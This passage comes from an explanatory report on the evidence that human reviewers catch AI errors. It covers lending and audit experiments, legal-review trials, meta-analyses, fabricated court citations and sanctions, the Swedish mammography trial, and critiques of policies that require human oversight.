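2. The researchers trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" model used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.
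3. The professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. A banker earned what one chosen applicant had repaid, and a human resources professional earned money for each correct sum.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. Human oversight did not prevent the model's bias from affecting the results.

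However, the professionals often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they often didn't, they earned no more than those who had no AI.

The professionals often overruled the AI, but partly to suit their own preferences among applicants, which influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it. A bank that counted overrides as evidence of meaningful human involvement would have rated their review highly. Overrides show that reviewers influence the outcome, but the bank would have to compare the overrides with later repayments to learn whether reviewers improve it.

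In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment was simpler than real lending, since each decision rested on six facts about a stranger and the payments were a few euros. But the participants had relevant jobs, and 55% said they often used decision-support software at work.

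Auditors can also give advice too little weight because it comes from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues asked auditors to evaluate a complex estimate in a client's accounts. The auditors received evidence contradicting the client's figure from either a human specialist or their firm's AI system. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller adjustments, especially when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

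Algorithm aversion can harm an audit even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. If the evidence supports a reduction of £10 million and the auditor proposes only £6 million because the evidence came from software, the accounts remain overstated by £4 million. An audit firm that trains its staff only to distrust AI might make this worse. Reviewers need to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and a general increase or decrease in trust does not teach them how.

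### Court papers, legal memos and law students

Most controlled experiments on AI in legal work use law students, who are easier to recruit than practising lawyers. The one most relevant to human review tested an AI assistant for checking debt claims. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can give the creditor a default judgment, but it should first confirm that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend an average of four minutes on each case, in which they must check more than a dozen requirements.

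The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. These problems got past human reviewers who were not using AI, so a fair assessment of AI-assisted review has to compare it with this baseline.

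The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the supporting passage or table in the original court papers. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. On the average requirement, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most on requirements that demanded a long search through the documents, reducing errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

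This task is easier to review than a summary of board minutes. The assistant has to answer every item in a fixed list of requirements, so the student would notice if it left one out, whereas a reviewer of the minutes has no list of the lawsuits that the summary should include. Each answer also points to evidence that the student can check in seconds.

Keeping reviewers in contact with the source also helped in an earlier experiment with 206 law students. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave some students AI summaries of legal complaints and others the complaints with AI highlighting. Highlighting reduced task time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, according to Worledge and colleagues, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. An audit firm could similarly give auditors the full text of board minutes with the important passages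 marked, although they might then skip the unmarked pages.

Other trials measured the quality of legal work done with AI rather than whether people caught its errors. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the trial that compared a legal research tool and a reasoning model with unaided work. It reports better work and productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of six tasks.

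In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, AI both helped and harmed. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 students wrote a memo summarising the law from a packet of sources, answered questions about it, wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's problem, and then revised the second memo. One group had AI for the first and last tasks, and the other only for the last.

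The students who used AI for the first memo wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They later wrote better second memos without it. One of the researchers, replying to critics on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), said the team had expected the opposite. The AI had apparently helped the students understand the sources.

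The last task is closer to review, because students had to decide which of the AI's suggestions to accept. They had 20 minutes, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* Students with weak memos tended to improve them, while some with strong memos made theirs worse. Revision can do more harm to a strong memo, just as a reviewer can do more harm when most of the AI's outputs are right.

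Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. A student whose second memo received an unusually high mark was probably a little lucky, so their next mark would tend to be lower even if AI had no effect. Every student used AI for the revision, so the researchers could not measure this effect in a group that revised without it. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, also told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed.

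Courts and bar associations require lawyers to verify AI output without knowing most of the quantities that determine whether such review is useful. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers can't rely on legal AI appropriately unless they know how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to detect, and that existing research barely describes any of the three.

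### People with AI against the better of the two

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the people or the AI.

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, people and AI working together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, and better than either alone when the people were better. Combining them reduced performance on decisions and improved it on content creation. Reviewing a credit score or a diagnosis is a decision, and regulators often require such review for tools that already outperform the average reviewer.

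Most of those experiments predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since analysed 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. They measure differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be combined:

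| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Generative AI has therefore left the basic pattern unchanged. AI usually helps people, but adding a person to the stronger performer usually doesn't help.

The second row rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The benchmark is also demanding, since researchers identify the better performer afterwards, while a bank or hospital has to choose in advance. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average can't predict the outcome of one particular kind of review. In many of the experiments, people wrote or solved problems with an AI rather than checking its finished work.

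AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they acknowledge is a small sample, and had an AI from a different model family check more.

The analysis did find that combinations of people and AI performed better when they divided the work. This was an association between studies rather than a controlled test, but it suggests that a reviewer might contribute more by doing something the AI can't do than by repeating its work.

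### Do explanations help reviewers?

The FDA's test for decision-support software assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation better if they see its basis. Experiments support this assumption for some kinds of explanation but not others.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The generic model's display showed that being a woman lowered the grade, but they still followed that model as often as the fair one. An explanation can therefore show what is wrong with a recommendation without changing what people do.

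Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which people accepted more wrong recommendations when the AI explained its reasoning or showed which parts of the input had influenced it. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade a reviewer who would have doubted the answer without it. Worledge and colleagues also cite more favourable results for explanations that let people check an answer against relevant evidence, which is why their own assistant quotes the court papers.

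These findings support the approach in the FDA's chemotherapy example, where the oncologist can open the studies, over a risk score that comes only with a list of contributing factors. People defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Explanations may also need to come with feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. By their count, only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). They tended to do better than that when participants had both explanations and feedback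 (*g* = 0.3), although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no effect.

A reviewer who never learns the outcome can't discover which explanations go with wrong answers. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the difference between studies with and without feedback might have another cause, such as easier tasks in the studies that gave it. The newer meta-analysis also found that people gained more when the AI's answers came with explanations, but that gain was measured against people working alone.

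### Warnings and training

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but the evidence for them is poor. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it no less than they followed the fair one.

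A general warning, such as a reminder about automation bias, doesn't help a reviewer decide about a particular case. A more specific warning, such as "this tool often misses fractures in the small bones of the hand", could be more useful because the reviewer would know where to look. The FRC's advice that reviewers should know a tool's main weaknesses is closer to this second kind of warning.

The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training, probably more than most firms would give every user of an AI tool, but they were still much less accurate when the advice contained errors. Because all of them were trained, the trial can't show how much the training helped. It does show that this much training is not enough by itself to make people reliable reviewers, so a certificate of completion is weak evidence of the competence that regulators require.

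### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The FRC suggests that audit reviewers should sometimes form their own view and compare the AI's output with it. Two experiments tested whether the order of these steps matters.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those given explanations alone, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that introduced them could expect complaints and attempts to get around them.

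Fogliato and colleagues, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), ran a similar experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower.

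Deciding first can therefore raise both *c* and *w*. Suppose it increases the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects from 30% to 50%, and the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils from 1% to 4%. With a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer makes 40 extra corrections and 24 extra mistakes in every 1,000 cases, so it helps. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer makes 10 extra corrections and about 28 extra mistakes.

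A firm could keep more of the benefit by treating a disagreement as a reason to look again rather than a reason to prefer the person's answer. A radiologist who sees a fracture where the software detects none could ask a colleague who has seen neither answer. This takes more time, but only for disputed cases. It wouldn't help where the radiologist and the software have made the same mistake.

### Feedback and incentives

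The largest improvement came from telling people immediately whether they were right and paying them for correct answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave had people solve reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. In their experiment with 450 participants, half received the feedback and a 20-cent bonus. The share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

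The rejection rate doubled, but the participants still accepted most of the wrong advice. If each rejection led to a right answer and the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the improvement would raise the highest tolerable *w* from about 1.1% to 2.2%. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Professionals often learn late, or never, whether their decisions were right. A lender learns about a default after months or years, and an auditor may never find out about a lawsuit that a summary omitted. Seeding reviewers' work with known errors, as the Global Privacy Assembly suggests, would measure their performance and give them quick feedback. For example, a firm could tell an auditor the same afternoon that the summary had left out a loan and show where the loan appeared in the minutes. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction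 on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

Pay incentives are harder to transfer from a laboratory to a workplace. Participants in the puzzle experiment earned money only for correct answers, but a firm can pay reviewers this way only for cases where it already knows the answer. A bonus for each error found would encourage reviewers to report errors that aren't there, and a bonus for each case finished would encourage them to approve everything.

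### What laboratory tasks leave out

Researchers put many errors into their experiments because otherwise they would have little to measure. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and half of the recommendations given to one group in the Pakistani trial contained inserted errors. The 22 physicians in that group diagnosed 132 cases. At an error rate of 1%, those cases would have contained one or two errors, too few to measure how often physicians catch them. Observing 100 errors at that rate would have required 10,000 diagnoses.

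Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a particular object. People missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, but 30% when only 1% did. The experiment didn't involve AI, and searching an image is simpler than reviewing an audit file. But a reviewer whose tool has been right 500 times in a row has a similar reason to stop looking carefully. Laboratory experiments in which errors are common may therefore overstate how many errors people would catch in a good tool's work.

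Inserted errors, such as a wrong diagnosis that a researcher writes into ChatGPT's answer, may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors a system makes itself. The physicians in Pakistan used GPT-4o and the Minnesota students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are far behind the models that professionals can use in late 2026. The newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which reduces *e*, but the experiments don't show whether the remaining mistakes are harder to notice.

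Liability could make reviewers check AI output more carefully or defer to it more. A lawyer who may face a fine has more reason to check a citation than a student who earns a small bonus in an experiment. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit may find it safer to follow the software, because a patient's lawyer could ask why the doctor overruled a correct warning. Participants in an experiment face neither pressure, and they know researchers will score their answers.

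The tasks in these experiments are usually shorter and tidier than professional work. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis use written cases that already contain the relevant facts, while a doctor in a consultation still has to find out what to ask. Berger and colleagues point out that the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had a single session with 30 cases and no practice. A loan officer who uses the same system for a year may learn where it fails or may stop reading the files, and a single session can't show which is more likely.

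## What practice shows about required review

Experiments measure how many errors people catch when they know they should be looking for them. At work, a reviewer may not look at all, and people outside the firm may never find out. Evidence from practice therefore has to show both whether the required review happens and whether it improves results.

### Fabricated citations in court papers

Courts have produced the largest public record of AI errors that reached the people relying on the work. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI made up, usually a fake citation. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

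Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five decisions a day in both periods, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

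Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Only the second group is evidence about professional review, and it has grown quickly:

| Year | American entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The pattern is similar in the UK. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) covers 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents. It provisionally classifies 64 as involving people without a lawyer, 18 as involving lawyers or their teams, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now.

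Counts of known cases differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research service Lexis had put a warning about suspect citations on 889 decisions and its competitor Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Why the count is not a failure rate

Researchers can't calculate how often lawyers' review fails because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many of those still contained a fabrication. The database includes a failure only if someone noticed it, a court wrote about it and Charlotin found the decision.

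The 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 are compatible with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100. If lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in that period and half of the failures reached the database, there would have been 722 failures, or about 0.07% of filings. If they filed only 100,000 and one failure in 20 reached the database, there would have been 7,220 failures, or about 7%.

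The trend is just as hard to interpret. If the number of failures doubled from 2025 to 2026 but lawyers used AI for four times as many filings, the failure rate would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fake citations, which would increase the count even if lawyers were making no more mistakes.

Some errors are also less likely to be counted, because a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. AI can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT had invented police testimony. Verifying every citation in the brief would not have revealed this, and a lawyer would have had to check the trial record.

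A researcher could estimate the failure rate by checking every citation in a random sample of lawyers' filings. This would reveal fabrications that opposing lawyers and judges had overlooked. Worledge and colleagues did a similar audit of default judgments in Los Angeles and found defects that the court's reviewers had missed.

### Sanctions and discipline

The database doesn't consistently record whether a lawyer checked a filing, but some court records do. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. By signing their briefs, the lawyers had certified that the citations were checked, but they admitted that they did not vet those from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*.

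California's State Bar announced three disciplinary matters on 13 April 2026:

- Sepideh Ardestani agreed to a one-year suspension, of which she had to serve 30 days, with a year's probation.
- The bar charged Omid Khalifeh with failures of competence and diligence, knowingly disobeying a court's rules and three counts of moral turpitude, over alleged AI misuse in a trademark case.
- It charged Steven Romeyn with a failure of diligence and with moral turpitude for misrepresentation, over alleged AI misuse in a personal injury case.

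When the bar announced these, only the first was a finding. According to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, Ardestani denied that AI had caused the errors in her motion and attributed them to handwritten notes, which she never produced. The State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition* does not determine what caused the errors. It records that most of the citations were wrong, two of the cases did not exist, and she took no steps to verify the citations before filing.

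The bar could therefore discipline her without proving that she had used AI. Her failure to verify was enough to breach the competence rule, and submitting a misleading document through gross negligence counted as moral turpitude. The duty to verify is easier to enforce than a rule that applies only to AI output, because lawyers rarely record where each sentence in a draft came from.

Vaquill found that only 116 of the database's 587 American entries involving lawyers, or about 20%, recorded a professional sanction. Of the 587 entries, 158 listed a sum above $1. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These sums include other parties' legal fees as well as fines.

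The most severe discipline usually involves more than a fake citation. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, neglected clients' matters and made other false statements to courts. Courts have also repeatedly treated lawyers more harshly when they tried to explain the errors away. Penalties are therefore a poor measure of how badly the original review failed.

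Some failures never reach a disciplinary authority. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer $999.99 for several motions with invented cases and quotations. The fine was one cent below the amount that must be reported to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

It is unclear whether these penalties have made other lawyers more careful. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that fake citations have continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, though there might have been even more without those measures. Training alone is not enough. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that his brief contained invented quotations,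 he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court fined him $2,500.

### Audit firms count how often they use their tools

Audit has no equivalent of the court database, because audit files are confidential and no opposing party can check them. The best evidence comes from regulators who can inspect the firms.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the UK's six largest audit firms certify automated tools, including AI and simpler data analysis, before staff use them. The FRC found that the firms did "no formal monitoring" to quantify how the tools affected audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025).

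KPMG's UK head of audit quality replied that measuring this effect was "a subjective matter", but that the firm carefully monitored the adoption of all its tools. Adoption rates don't measure the effect. A firm could know that 95% of its teams use a tool that summarises board minutes without knowing whether those teams find more lawsuits than before, or whether anyone checks the summaries.

No single number captures the quality of an audit, as KPMG says, but a firm can measure parts of it. For example, it could have a second auditor read 50 sets of minutes and count the important matters that neither the summary nor the first auditor had identified. The FRC urged firms to define such measures and said they had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started, according to a press report on caalley, a website for Indian accountants.

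The FRC's finding is about monitoring and does not show that the tools or the reviewers performed badly. It means the firms couldn't use measured results to justify more or less human review in 2025. The missing measurements matter more under the FRC's later guidance, which lets firms reduce review when a tool performs consistently well in testing.

Overall inspection results don't show whether AI tools affected audit quality. In 2026 the FRC judged that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). AI may have made no difference, or it may have helped some teams and harmed others. To find out, the FRC would have to compare similar audits that used the tools differently.

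American inspections have the same limitation. The PCAOB reported that the share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. Its inspectors choose many audits because they seem risky, so these percentages don't represent audits in general. The published reports describe what was wrong with the auditors' work, such as too little testing of revenue, but don't normally indicate whether AI produced any of that work.

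Generative AI probably had little effect on those results. In mid-2024, firms told PCAOB staff that they used it mainly for administration and research, and some did not yet allow it in audit procedures. Inspections of more recent audits could reveal more, but only if inspectors record which tools the team used and how it reviewed their output. The PCAOB also has no formal definition of audit quality. George Botic, its acting chair at the time, wanted one and thought the board should study AI's effects, according to Accounting Today.

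### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Medicine has much stronger evidence about results, because researchers can randomly assign patients and eventually learn of many missed diagnoses. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared two ways of reading mammograms from nearly 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

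In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after following the women for two years to count interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due, and some are cancers that the radiologists missed.

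| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

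The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and it met that standard. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

The trial tested a reallocation of human work in which radiologists did 44% fewer readings. One radiologist instead of two read the mammograms of women with lower scores, while two still read those of women with the highest score. The trial is therefore not evidence that adding a human reviewer to an AI system improves it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software didn't decide alone in any group, so the trial can't show how many cancers the remaining radiologist caught that the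 software would have missed.

The trial is good evidence that more human readings don't always produce a safer result. A hospital that required two radiologists to read every mammogram would do about 48,000 more readings for a group of this size, and the trial gave no sign that it would miss fewer cancers. But the result applies to one AI system in a screening programme that already had two readers. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for the software to save.

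### Do doctors detect less after working with AI?

A reviewer can catch a machine's omissions only if they can still do the task without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied this ability at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination.

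One study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If AI caused the whole difference, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

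This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the drop. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for several differences between the patients, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that calling the drop "deskilling" was probably premature. The number of colonoscopies in the study had risen from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more.

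The examinations done with AI support this objection. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate of 28.4% without it. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

It is also unclear whether any effect would last. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched less attentively on days without AI because they had become used to its prompts. If so, they could recover their attention quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill would need. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI.

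The study is therefore a good reason to monitor reviewers' unaided performance, but weak evidence of how much AI reduces it. Monitoring matters most where the reviewer is supposed to be an independent check. For example, a hospital that relies on doctors to find what the software missed needs to know whether their unaided detection rate has fallen.

### Lending and insurance

Lenders commonly record how often staff override a credit score, but bank supervisors in the United States, the UK and the EU do not appear to publish these rates. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. The regulators did not test what people did in the other uses. The ICO found that employers often overestimated human involvement in recruitment, and lenders may do so too.

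One of the few published override rates comes from Polish job centres, where, from 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the digital-rights foundation Panoptykon. The low rate suggests, but does not prove, that staff did little review, because the software was crude and used only a few dozen answers.

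Enforcement against lenders has mostly concerned duties other than careful human review. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for not explaining to a customer with a good credit record why its software had rejected their credit card application. In 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included failing to test its models for unfair effects.

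Health insurance provides a clearer example of human review that was mainly a formality. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American insurer Cigna that identified claims whose tests or treatments did not match the patient's diagnosis. A Cigna doctor then signed off the denials in batches.

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials and that the doctors did not open the patients' files. Under state laws, an insurer's doctor was generally expected to consider the case before rejecting a claim on medical grounds.

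Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, and that it sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care.

The first part of this reply is important because the case is evidence of how little a required approval can involve when software prepares the decision, not of how well people review AI. The argument about timing is only partly convincing, because a patient who has already had a test can still be billed for it. One patient ProPublica interviewed had to fight the denial of a $350 claim for a vitamin D test until an outside reviewer overturned it.

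Patients' appeals can correct some of these decisions, but most people don't appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed, according to the health research organisation KFF. These figures cover denials made with and without AI. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and a doctor may add new evidence, so the reversal rate doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong.

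The time records exposed the problem at Cigna. A list of signatures would have shown a doctor's approval on every denial. Since 2025, California law has required a qualified clinician to decide on medical necessity, a rule that would be hard to enforce from signatures alone. Regulators need evidence of what the clinician examined and for how long.

### Can a review requirement protect a bad system?

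Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and some required oversight to be meaningful. His argument has three main steps:

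1. Experiments and case studies show that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect. They miss errors, and sometimes override good advice.
2. A policy that relies on such oversight therefore gives false reassurance. It allows a government to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes.
3. When harm occurs, the agency and the software company can blame the official who was supposed to prevent it.

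Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify why it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Experiments give the first step considerable support, but there are exceptions. People can check a citation reliably if they look it up, and the students who reviewed debt claims with links to the evidence became faster and more accurate. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that for oversight to work, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. Cigna's doctors had the power to reject a denial, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they couldn't have understood the patient's situation.

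In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux proposes designing institutions that don't depend on trusting them, for example by having several people share decisions and justify them. This would address some of Green's concerns without abandoning oversight, but sharing decisions costs more, and two people who both trust the software may make the same mistake.

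Green's second step, that review requirements lead agencies to adopt worse systems, is harder to prove because researchers would need to compare what agencies adopt with and without such requirements. Many newer rules also combine review with other safeguards. The EU AI Act has separate duties on data quality and accuracy, which a provider can't satisfy just by having a human overseer. The FRC expects an audit firm to test a tool as well as review its output.

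Supporters of human involvement also value it for giving applicants someone who will listen and explain. This is a good reason to provide human intervention on request, but a poor defence of an officer who approves refusals without speaking to the applicant or opening the file.

Green's demand for evidence seems right even if his claim about legitimising bad systems remains unproven. A regulator that allows riskier software because a person will review it is relying on a testable assumption about that person's performance.

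### Have regulators tested their own requirements?

None of the main regulators of audit, banking, medical devices or legal practice in the United States, the UK or the EU appears to have published a study that compares results with and without the human review it requires. Some have investigated part of the question:

| Body | What it examined | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Whether recruiters were meaningfully involved in decisions | Whether their involvement made the decisions better |
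| FRC | How six audit firms certified and monitored automated tools | How many errors auditors catch in the tools' output |
| FDA | Studies of clinicians using particular devices | Whether clinicians examine the basis of recommendations from exempt software |
| European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Whether overseers prevented discrimination in an experiment | Whether oversight under the AI Act works in real organisations |

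There will be no evidence from real compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act until its duties apply. The Joint Research Centre came closest to providing such evidence, because it tested one of the Act's aims and is part of the European Commission, which proposed the Act.

Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, report that before California's State Bar replaced its guidance in 2026, its working group studied developments in the technology, watched demonstrations of AI agents and considered whether the existing rules needed to change. They report no measurement of whether lawyers had verified more of their work since the first version in 2023.

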